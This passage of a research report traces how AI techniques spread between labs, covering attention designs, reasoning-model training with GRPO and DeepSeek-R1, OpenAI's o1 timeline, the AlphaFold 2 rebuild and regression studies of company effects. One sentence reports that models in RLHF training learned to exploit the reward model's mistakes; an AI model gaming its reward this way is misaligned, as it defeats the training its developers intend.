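| | June 2026 | MiniMax | MiniMax-M3, own variant | No | 9 |
| | August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, own variant | Yes | 11 |

Two months after the grouped-query attention paper appeared, Meta became the first other lab to release a model using the method. A fifth lab had done so after 14 months. Two months leaves little time to plan and pretrain a large model, so Meta had probably chosen the design before the paper appeared. The idea is also simple, and Ainslie and colleagues credit another programmer, Markus Rabe, with developing it independently and publishing code for it.

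Another lab first adopted latent attention four months after its release. For DeepSeek's sparse attention, the gap was five months from V3.2-Exp, or two from the full V3.2 release in December. Three of the nine labs, including DeepSeek, have used latent attention in the 29 months since its release. Only DeepSeek and Alibaba have used content-based sparse attention in the 13 months since V3.2-Exp, and only Alibaba and Moonshot have used linear hybrids. Google is the only one of the nine with good evidence of multi-query attention in a main model.

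### Why labs chose other designs

Taking these figures at face value, spread appears to have slowed sharply between 2023 and 2026. Secrecy can't be the cause, because DeepSeek published the designs and the weights. The other labs also knew about them. Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, describe DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention in detail, yet none of the Qwen models in their inventory uses latent attention.

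A lab that already uses grouped-query attention has made most of the available memory saving. In the 80-layer example, sharing 8 sets of keys and values saves 293 GB, and switching to latent attention saves only another 21 GB. A new design also requires rewriting the software that trains and serves the model. Moonshot's researchers said they alternated whole layers of two kinds of attention in Kimi Linear, instead of mixing both within each layer, because it made the infrastructure simpler and training stable.

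Some developers have tried a design and gone back. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used a linear hybrid in two models in 2025, returned to full grouped-query attention for M2, and then moved to a mixture of dense and sparse layers for M3. Mistral used latent attention in Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 and grouped-query attention in Mistral Medium 3.5 four months later. Both companies had already used the designs they dropped, so ignorance of those designs cannot explain the changes.

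The strongest open models show the same variety. Tan and colleagues examined eleven that ranked near the top of a public index in September 2026. One used only grouped-query attention, others used sparse attention or linear hybrids, and all eleven kept some way of looking up individual tokens.

For designs that replace one another, the date of the fifth adopter depends heavily on how many alternatives labs had. The time to the first follower depends less on this, but the three figures (two, four and five months) are too few and too close together to show a trend. All three designs were public from the start, so they can't show how a design spreads when its inventor keeps it secret.

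### From DeepSeek to larger companies

The matrix sizes in released weights show how many sets of keys and values the attention heads share and how much the model compresses them. The accompanying code shows how to run the design.

DeepSeek had a particular reason to look for savings because, as Josephson notes, US export controls limited its access to the best chips. He argues that the most valuable techniques need a lot of compute to find and test, which favours rich labs. Latent attention is a partial exception, because a lab with relatively little compute developed it first. Richer companies then adopted the design. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company far larger than DeepSeek, used it in LongCat-Flash and later built its own form of sparse attention. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) cites DeepSeek's reports on V2, V3, V3.2-Exp and V3.2.

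Zhipu AI adopted both latent attention and DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5, 21 months after the first appeared and 5 months after the second. The difference probably reflects the timing of Zhipu's training runs more than how long the company took to understand each design. Zhipu then improved on DeepSeek's sparse attention. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 uses one indexer for every four sparse layers, which avoids repeating the most compute-intensive remaining step. GLM-5.2 and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which also reuses selections across layers, both came out in June 2026. Three months later, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash reused selections across layers too, along with some keys and values. DeepSeek may have learned this from companies that had copied its design, or all three may have noticed the same inefficiency independently. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026,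 combines Moonshot's linear attention with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention.

Other companies have built on an existing model instead of designing their own. *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026), published by Hugging Face, gives the example of the American start-up Deep Cogito, which released Cogito v2.1 in November 2025. Cogito v2.1 is a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3, so it also uses latent attention. The paper suggests that Chinese labs tend to arrive at similar designs without copying because they face similar limits on compute, cost and regulation. Those limits may well explain why so many of them worked on long contexts at the same time, but they probably don't explain why GLM-5 used DeepSeek's specific mechanism.

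OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't describe the attention mechanisms in their latest closed models, so outsiders don't know whether DeepSeek's designs have reached the American labs with the most compute.

### Google's long context

Google might have a better design than any of these and be keeping it secret. *google seemingly solved efficient attention*, a post on the forum LessWrong that its writer labels speculative, argues that Google probably has a form of attention whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. In a test of finding a fact in a text of up to a million tokens, Google's Gemini models scored far better for their cost than their rivals. Claude Opus 4.5, which the writer considers the closest competitor to Gemini 3 Flash, cost ten times as much. Google was also letting people use Gemini almost without limit for free.

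The test scores are weak evidence about attention. The writer points out that the final version of Gemini 2.5 Flash beat its preview version for less money, although the two very likely shared an architecture, so something else must have produced the improvement. Google's engineers attribute Gemini 3 Flash's quality to more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A commenter also objected that finding one fact is a narrow test, since long documents usually require combining information from many places.

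Low prices could also have other explanations. In a discussion under the blog post on subquadratic attention, its author cites the argument that Google's own chips offer more memory per system than Nvidia's. More memory allows bigger caches and more simultaneous users without changing attention. Google could also be selling at a thin margin or a loss, although the LessWrong writer doubts that a subsidy could be large enough.

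Published methods have since matched Google on at least some measures. DeepSeek reports that V4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context benchmarks with a million-token window. This self-reported result doesn't show that DeepSeek can serve such inputs as cheaply as Google. If the result holds, any lead Gemini 3 Pro had on these benchmarks in November 2025 lasted about five months, until V4's preview in April 2026. If the supposed secret dates back to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which offered a million-token window in February 2024, the lead could have lasted up to 26 months.

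Google's publications don't settle the question either. It published both multi-query and grouped-query attention, and a Gemini product manager helped teach Spangher, Queiruga and colleagues' *Efficient Transformers* (2025), a conference tutorial that covered sparse attention. Google also published Titans, a design with a long-term memory that some readers suspect Gemini uses. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought another lab would have adopted Titans within a year if it worked well at scale. Google could still be holding back its best work, and Google DeepMind now delays some of its papers.

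Another commenter couldn't recall any lab whose lead depended on an entirely secret algorithm, and thought that leads more often come from knowing the settings that make a published method work. The history of mixture-of-experts fits that view. However, the commenter couldn't have recalled an algorithm that had stayed secret.

The evidence shows that Google handles long inputs well and at a low price, but a hybrid of known designs on chips with plenty of memory could do the same. Of Google's models, outsiders can inspect only those with open weights. Gemma 4, the most recent of these in Tan and colleagues' inventory, has four or five layers that attend only to nearby tokens for each layer that attends to the whole text. That design is conventional and published, but Google would have good reason to leave a secret one out of a model that anyone can download.

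## Release dates and recipes: reasoning-model training

Labs published mixture-of-experts and the newer forms of attention before most of their rivals used them, but OpenAI developed reasoning-model training in private. It seems to have had an early version working by November 2023, but it released no model trained that way until o1-preview in September 2024. By January 2025, four other labs on the panel had released reasoning models and DeepSeek had published instructions for building one.

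### Rewarding correct answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, or intermediate working, before it gives its answer. Ordinary models can also show their working if asked. Google researchers found in January 2022 that a few worked examples in the prompt greatly improved scores on maths problems, according to *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, a history of the technique. Developers train reasoning models to produce the kind of working that leads to right answers, which distinguishes them from ordinary models.

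This training is a form of reinforcement learning. It needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with one numerical answer or a coding task with a set of tests, but nobody has to write out solutions for the model to imitate. The model attempts each question several times, picking each token partly at random, so some attempts may succeed where others fail. The program scores every attempt, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Over many thousands of questions, this reinforces habits that tend to produce correct answers, such as checking a result or starting again with another approach.

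In RLHF, by contrast, the score usually comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The model in training can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this happened in large training runs, so DeepSeek used only fixed rules to score maths, coding and logic. The score gave equal weight to a correct answer and to keeping the working and the answer in separate, marked sections.

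### The GRPO method

DeepSeek's procedure for turning scores into parameter changes is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) in February 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

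Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero. Training raises the probability of the two correct answers strongly and lowers that of the six wrong ones more gently. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

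If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The questions therefore have to be hard but still solvable, and larger groups make a mix of right and wrong answers more likely. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will fail all eight attempts 34% of the time, but will fail all sixteen only 12% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers who use GRPO often take far more samples per question than they do with other methods, and this is one reason why.

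Training changes the parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

J = (1/G) · Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · D

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Making a correct answer likelier raises ρᵢ and so raises J. The clip function holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which stops one batch of answers from changing the model too much. With ε = 0.2, a correct answer from the example contributes 1.73 × 1.1 = 1.90 when it is 1.1 times as likely as before, and 1.73 × 1.2 = 2.08 at 1.2 times. It still contributes 2.08 at 1.5 times, so making it likelier than 1.2 times does not increase its contribution. The last term, D, grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

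The usual method before GRPO was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses the same clipping but calculates advantages differently. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the score each answer will get. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it needs much less memory and computation. GRPO wasn't essential for training reasoning models, because a lab with enough chips could use PPO.

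### From a maths model to R1

DeepSeek had therefore published the formula seven months before o1-preview, but the model in its February 2024 paper was not a reasoning model in the later sense. It had 7 billion parameters and could write at most 1,024 tokens per answer, and a trained reward model scored its answers. GRPO modestly raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4's 52.9%.

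For R1-Zero, the experiment behind R1, DeepSeek's researchers applied nearly the same formula to the far larger base model of DeepSeek-V3. They replaced the reward model with fixed rules and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school maths exam, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer during training, although the rules did not reward length.

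R1-Zero's reasoning mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. To fix this, the researchers started again with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a selection of its own answers mixed with ordinary tasks, and ran reinforcement learning once more. The readable examples cut the AIME score to 59.0%, and the later stages raised it to 79.8% in the finished R1.

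Rivals would have struggled to guess some of the settings. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, the researchers set ε to 10, so the upper limit on ρ was 11. They found that a low ε cut off the learning signal for many tokens and a high ε could make training unstable. The paper has also grown since January 2025. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open reasoning models at the non-profit institute Ai2, suggests in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that DeepSeek may have added its diagram of the stages for the version in the journal *Nature*. Labs that read the first version may therefore have had less information than readers have now.

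Other researchers doubt that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to reason from scratch. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* describes tests by Sea AI Lab in which several base models corrected themselves before any such training. In another experiment, a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved by 21% on a set of MATH problems when researchers rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29% for genuine rewards. DeepSeek's researchers partly agree, writing that the base models already had much of the potential. If so, a lab with a good base model was closer to a reasoning model than it appeared, which helps explain how quickly rivals followed.

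### The timeline

The earliest evidence of OpenAI's work is a news report from 22 November 2023, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*. Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported that several OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a powerful discovery in a letter, before the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, gives the project's name as Q*. According to the leak, the new model could solve certain maths problems if it had vast computing resources.

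Times in the table are in calendar months. The dates for DeepSeek's preview, Google, xAI and Anthropic come from *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, and those for R1 and Kimi k1.5 come from the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*.

| Date | Lab | Event | Months after Q* report | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 | OpenAI | Reuters reports Q* | 0 | |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek | GRPO paper | 3 | |
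| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | 10 | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite preview | 12 | 2 |
| Late November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ, with open weights | 12 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 13 | 3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 paper and weights | 14 | 4 |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi k1.5, with a detailed report but no weights | 14 | 4 |
| February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | 15 | 5 |
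| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Mistral | Magistral | 19 | 9 |

Meta is missing because Llama 4, its main April 2025 release, had no reasoning version. By then, Meta was therefore at least seven months behind OpenAI.

Treating November 2023 as the private date assumes that Q* developed into o1. Lambert thought it had when writing Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* in the days after the release. Buck agrees in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that counts ten months of secrecy from the same news report. OpenAI's announcement of o1 doesn't mention Q*. If the two were unrelated, the private date is unknown, but it must still have been some time before September 2024, because OpenAI had to train and test the model.

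The first public sign of the technique is o1-preview, though a case can also be made for the Reuters story. Rivals could learn from that story that OpenAI had a model that was good at maths, but not what kind of training had produced it, and it gave no results to check. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, disclosed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and it included scores. On the 2024 AIME, o1-preview averaged 44.6% and the still unreleased full o1 averaged 74.4%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model.

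| Delay counted from | To the first follower (DeepSeek, November 2024) | To the fifth lab (Moonshot, January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest possible private date, if Q* led to o1 (November 2023) | At least 12 months | At least 14 months |
| First public sign (September 2024) | 2 months | 4 months |
| Published recipe (January 2025) | 2 months before the recipe | 0 months |

Several of these models were previews or side projects. Without R1-Lite, QwQ and Flash Thinking, DeepSeek and Moonshot are the joint first followers, four months after o1-preview, and Anthropic is the fifth lab, after five months. The count also relies on developers' descriptions of their models. A model can learn to write long chains of thought by imitating another model's, without any reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek made six smaller versions of R1 this way, so long chains of thought don't by themselves show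 that a lab has the training method.

The 12 months between the Q* report and DeepSeek's preview overstate how long OpenAI kept a finished technique to itself, because researchers had a promising result in November 2023 but needed time to turn it into a product. Lambert thought OpenAI spent those months making the method stable. However, Q* may have been working for some time before the leak, which would make the true head start longer.

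### Copying, parallel work and proof

Alibaba, Google and Moonshot can't have copied DeepSeek's recipe from the R1 paper, because Alibaba and Google released their models before it came out and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 the same day. xAI and Anthropic followed within about five weeks. They could have borrowed details from the paper, but they had probably started work before it came out. The paper mattered more to developers further behind. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*, it set off a wave of replication attempts, and Meta reportedly formed special teams to study R1. Ai2 released its reasoning model, Olmo 3, in November 2025, ten months after R1. Lambert says that the team was working at the limit of Ai2's organisational capacity, and that it added reasoning to its existing training process instead of rebuilding R1's.

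In its announcement, OpenAI said that performance improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking, which gave rivals a reason to put more compute into the method. It didn't describe the reward, the training questions or the algorithm, and it hid the raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons.

Lambert's guesses show how little an informed reader could work out from this. He thought that o1 probably generated several candidates for each reasoning step and scored them with a reward model that could judge individual steps. He also thought that OpenAI had likely paid skilled people to write complex reasoning as training examples, and that an open copy of o1 would be harder to build than a copy of ChatGPT had been. Four months later, DeepSeek matched o1's published AIME score with rule-based rewards for the final answer, no search and only a few thousand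 starting examples. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Lambert was wrong about o1, but DeepSeek evidently didn't need the methods he described.

There is good evidence that rivals were already close. DeepSeek had been using reinforcement learning on maths since at least February 2024. Its list of contributors to R1 credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for maths, but gives no date for the rewards. Researchers elsewhere had published most of the other pieces. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* lists STaR, a 2022 method that fine-tuned a model on its own correct reasoning; comparisons of step-by-step and final-answer rewards from DeepMind (November 2022) and OpenAI (May 2023); and an August 2024 paper on the benefits of computing for longer at inference. In November 2024, the same month as DeepSeek's preview, Ai2 published Tülu 3, which included reinforcement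 learning with checkable answers and gave the method its usual name.

The 69 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek's preview also suggest that DeepSeek had already begun some of the work when o1-preview came out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses a rough figure of three months for a new training run, plus time to work out what to do. Reinforcement learning on an existing base model can take less time, but DeepSeek would still have needed questions, automatic checkers and software that could handle very long answers.

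The argument against parallel work is that no other lab released a reasoning model in the ten months after the Q* report, when the project's name was public and the main ideas were in print. *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, a LessWrong comment, recalls countless discussions in 2022 and 2023 of reinforcement learning on chains of thought and asks why no competitor had tried it at a decent scale. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies knew about the technique. If this hearsay is true, rivals were further from a reasoning model than OpenAI believed.

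Eight rivals went ten months without releasing a reasoning model, and then four of them did so in a little over four months. This cluster is hard to explain unless o1 prompted it. Epoch AI compares it to the four-minute mile, which runners had failed to break for years until Roger Bannister did it in 1954 and others soon followed. In the same way, a lab that sees a method succeed elsewhere will put far more people and chips into it. *Why Chinese AI has stunned the world* (2025) quotes Altman as writing, shortly after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, that it was relatively easy to copy something that you know works, and extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will.

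Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Its writer finds this believable but gives no source. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, nearly all of the five-month delay in the table went to scaling up, testing and preparing a product. Two weeks would be too short to build the whole system from nothing, but it could be enough to change the reward and lengthen the answers in an existing RLHF system.

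o1's proof that the method worked and rivals' parallel work explain the speed better together than either does alone. Rivals already had the components, and o1 gave them a reason to combine them. Compute was not much of an obstacle either, because labs could apply the method to a model they already had. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and offers a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Meta still released no reasoning version of Llama 4, although it had plenty of chips, the published recipe and, reportedly, teams assigned to study it.

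The releases may also have clustered because several followers' base models were improving in 2024. DeepSeek finished its strongest one, V3, only that December. If the method needed a base model of about that quality, some rivals couldn't have released a good reasoning model much earlier, even if they had known how to train one. Because there was only one such episode, with one trigger, we can't fully separate the effect of better base models from the effect of labs learning the method.

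### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2 without the paper

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is a second case of a rebuild before publication. DeepMind showed its results in a prediction contest, CASP14, at the end of 2020, but didn't publish a full description until 15 July 2021. On the same day, about seven months after the contest, a small team of academics published RoseTTAFold, a program of the same kind.

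According to Epoch AI, academics already knew from DeepMind that AlphaFold 2 went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a finished structure, that it used attention, and that the part that produced the structure treated a protein the same way however it was turned in space. They didn't know the specific architecture, the measure of error that DeepMind trained against or its training tricks. OpenAI's rivals were in roughly the same position with o1, since they had a proven result and a general description of the method.

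RoseTTAFold, the rebuild, was good but less accurate than AlphaFold 2. It averaged 80.3% on the contest proteins, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match to the true shape. Epoch AI's writer read these figures off a graph. RoseTTAFold probably also used less compute, about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations against an estimated 3 × 10²¹, so the missing details may not explain the whole gap.

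The two papers came out together, so the academics can't have worked from DeepMind's. A proven result and a rough outline can therefore be enough for a team with far fewer resources than a frontier lab to produce a near-copy in months. How much the proof itself contributed is less clear, because academic groups had been working on protein structure for decades. Secrecy may still have had value, since DeepMind kept a clear lead in accuracy until the day it published. Frontier labs caught up more fully with o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly above the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1 four months earlier, though OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in the meantime.

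### Training methods since R1

Early reasoning models reasoned at length even on easy questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the first to be presented as a single model in which users could switch long reasoning on and off. Alibaba's Qwen3 offered a similar switch in April 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in August. Rivals could see this feature in the product, but the training that makes one model good at both modes is harder to see.

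The dates are better for multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a change in the training process itself. Reinforcement learning on maths, coding and computer use in a single run tends to improve one skill at the expense of another. Multi-teacher distillation avoids this by first training a separate specialist model for each subject, which different teams can do at the same time. A general model then writes its own answers to questions from every subject, and training moves its probabilities, token by token, towards those of the relevant specialist. The specialists are the lab's own models, not a competitor's.

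Lambert traces the method to the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, which described it in its MiMo Flash v2 report in January 2026. DeepSeek used it three months later, in April, to train V4 with more than ten specialists, and Nvidia used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, five months after Xiaomi's report. DeepSeek was already close to this method, since it had trained six specialists for V3.2 in December 2025 and merged them by fine-tuning one model on their answers.

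These three months are counted from the publication of a recipe. Counted that way, the first follower on o1's technique came two months before a recipe was published. DeepSeek is the only lab on the panel that Interconnects lists as a user of Xiaomi's method. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention the method, but that model came out in the same month as Xiaomi's model. Microsoft, which isn't on the panel, also trained specialist models for MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026, but combined them by fine-tuning on their written reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't published comparable recipes for their latest models, so they could have used the method before Xiaomi did, or not at all.

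## Statistical studies: how much technique separates the developers

The histories of mixture-of-experts, attention and reasoning-model training can only cover techniques that became public. Statistical studies look at many models together. Some count the published innovations that each model uses. Others estimate how much better a developer's models perform than expected from their training compute, which can reveal an advantage even when nobody outside the company knows its source.

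### Epoch AI's count of innovations

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in Epoch AI's *Who is leading in AI?*, counted how often the largest language models used each company's innovations. They started from a survey of the field and credited each innovation to the earliest paper they could find that introduced it. They then read the papers on the ten publicly documented models with the most training compute before June 2023, including Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla, Meta's LLaMA and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and recorded which innovations each used. Their final list had 26 innovations that came at least partly from a company and that at least one of the ten models used.

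| Company | Innovations originated | Uses across the ten models | Uses per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

An innovation from any of the three companies was used in about four of the ten models on average. Google had the highest total because it had produced more innovations, which spread no further than the other companies'. The method also counts a company's use of its own ideas, so PaLM added to Google's total.

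Cottier and colleagues advised particular caution with these results because their choices of innovations, origins and models were somewhat arbitrary. If they had left out prompting with worked examples, Meta and OpenAI would have swapped places. They excluded one common technique, restarting a training run from a saved copy when errors spike, because they suspected that many developers used it without reporting it. Any count based on papers has this problem, since it counts unreported techniques as unused.

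Cottier and colleagues also left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because OpenAI and Google had published too little about them. Their count therefore describes a period when the strongest labs still explained their models, and it is out of date in other ways too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3, whereas Cottier and colleagues had found Chinese companies well behind American ones in research impact. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so his list probably overstates the Chinese share.

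A count also gives every innovation the same weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing older and newer designs at different amounts of compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, most of the gain came from two changes, the switch from recurrent networks to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6 times at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³, so the exact sizes of the gains are doubtful. Even so, a lab that lacked one major innovation could be much further behind than a lab that lacked most of the others on the 2023 list.

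### Separating scale from technique

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from everything else. Their data covered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight models from a public leaderboard. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data.

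Their regression has the form

Yᵢ = β₀ + β · log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

where Yᵢ is the log-odds of model i's score, ln(y/(1 − y)), and cᵢ is its training compute. The other terms divide up whatever compute doesn't explain:

- δₜ is the same for every model released in the same period, and stands for progress that the whole field shares. The three periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The first is the baseline, with δ = 0.
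- νⱼ is the same for every model from developer j. This is the company effect, or "secret sauce", measured against a baseline of small developers.
- εᵢ is left over for each individual model.

They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. Dividing any other term by β and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. For the last period, δ is 0.692, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is about 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a typical model from the last period.

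In the next table, the middle column gives each component's share of the differences between models, with ranges covering four samples (all 809 models, the 122 from ten major developers, and the larger and smaller halves of those 122). The right-hand column gives each component's share of the rise in the best score, from 30.2% (Llama 2 70B, in the first period) to 84.6% (GPT-4.5, in the last).

| Component | Share of differences between models | Contribution to the rise in the best score (log-odds) |
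|---|---|---|
| Scale | 32% of all models' differences, 45% of major developers' | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | 3–10% | +0.7 |
| Company effect | 14–18% in the headline result, up to 34% in some samples | +0.3 |
| Model effect | 32–47% | −1.3 |

Compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale, which they summarise as 80 to 90%. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models, and that increase alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed. The model effect is negative because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size, even by OpenAI's standards.

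This result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute is a guess. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or training data, so the researchers used a third party's estimates, as they did for other large closed models. When they left all these models out, the best model of the last period was DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%. Scale then contributed 1.5 and shared progress 0.7, while the rise in the score works out at about 1.8. Scale is still the largest factor, but it no longer accounts for the whole rise.

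A 5,000-fold difference in compute also accumulated over about two years. Rival labs releasing models in the same month are much closer in compute, so technique can matter more between them. Having twice a rival's compute adds 0.24 in log-odds. In the full sample, Google's company effect exceeds DeepSeek's by 0.35, more than the effect of doubling compute.

Technique also mattered more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and shared progress and company effects contributed about equally. With small developers included, the compute needed fell 8,000-fold.

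### What a company effect contains

Mertens and colleagues define the company effect, or "secret sauce", more broadly than hidden techniques. It includes good datasets, teacher models (whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller model), fine-tuning strategies and engineering skill. The table lists their estimates for the ten major developers. Most of the compute factors come from applying their formula to the published coefficients.

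| Developer | Company effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Equivalent compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

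The company effect probably doesn't mainly measure secret techniques, because that would put Microsoft and Nvidia far ahead of OpenAI and Google in knowledge, which is hard to believe. Data is a more likely explanation for Microsoft. Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of training on synthetic data, which is text that another model has written for training. A method for making such data counts as a technique, but the finished dataset doesn't, and a rival that learned the method would still have to make its own data.

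Teacher models also distort the estimates. The compute formula counts only a model's own parameters and training text, so it leaves out the compute used to train the model's teacher. A distilled model therefore appears to have been much more efficient to create than it was, and the regression attributes the difference to the developer or to the individual model.

The estimates are weakest for the companies of most interest here. OpenAI's standard error is compatible with an efficiency anywhere from a fifth to about 550 times that of a small developer. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ranking of developers changes with the sample. Among the 61 largest models from the major developers, the effects for Google and DeepSeek are almost identical, at 2.45 and 2.43.

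Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After accounting for compute, developer and release period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute. Developers presumably don't forget their techniques between models, but some models specialise and some experiments turn out badly. A large efficiency gap between two companies' models is therefore weak evidence of a gap in knowledge.

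Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of the efficiency gain is specific to particular companies. Their regression can't measure how slowly, because it gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period. Suppose Lab A and Lab B each release one model a quarter for two years. If Lab A has a technique worth four times the compute and Lab B copies it after a year, Lab A's average advantage, measured in logarithms, is a factor of two. The average is the same if the technique is worth twice the compute and Lab B doesn't copy it during the two years. The gap between the company effects is therefore the same in both cases, although the delay is 12 months in the first and at least 24 in the second.

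Once a technique has spread to every company, it also becomes part of shared progress, and the estimates don't show when that happened. Separate company effects for each period would help, but Mertens and colleagues had too few models from each company to estimate them. A company's gains partway through the study period end up mostly in the leftover term for individual models, along with failed experiments and noise.

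### Turning months into compute

The estimate of shared progress does give a rough price for being late. The midpoint of the first period is about 1 April 2023 and that of the last is mid-November 2024, some 19.5 months later. If the 7.5-fold gain accrued evenly, a lab that is *d* months behind on shared techniques loses a factor of

7.5^(*d*/19.5)

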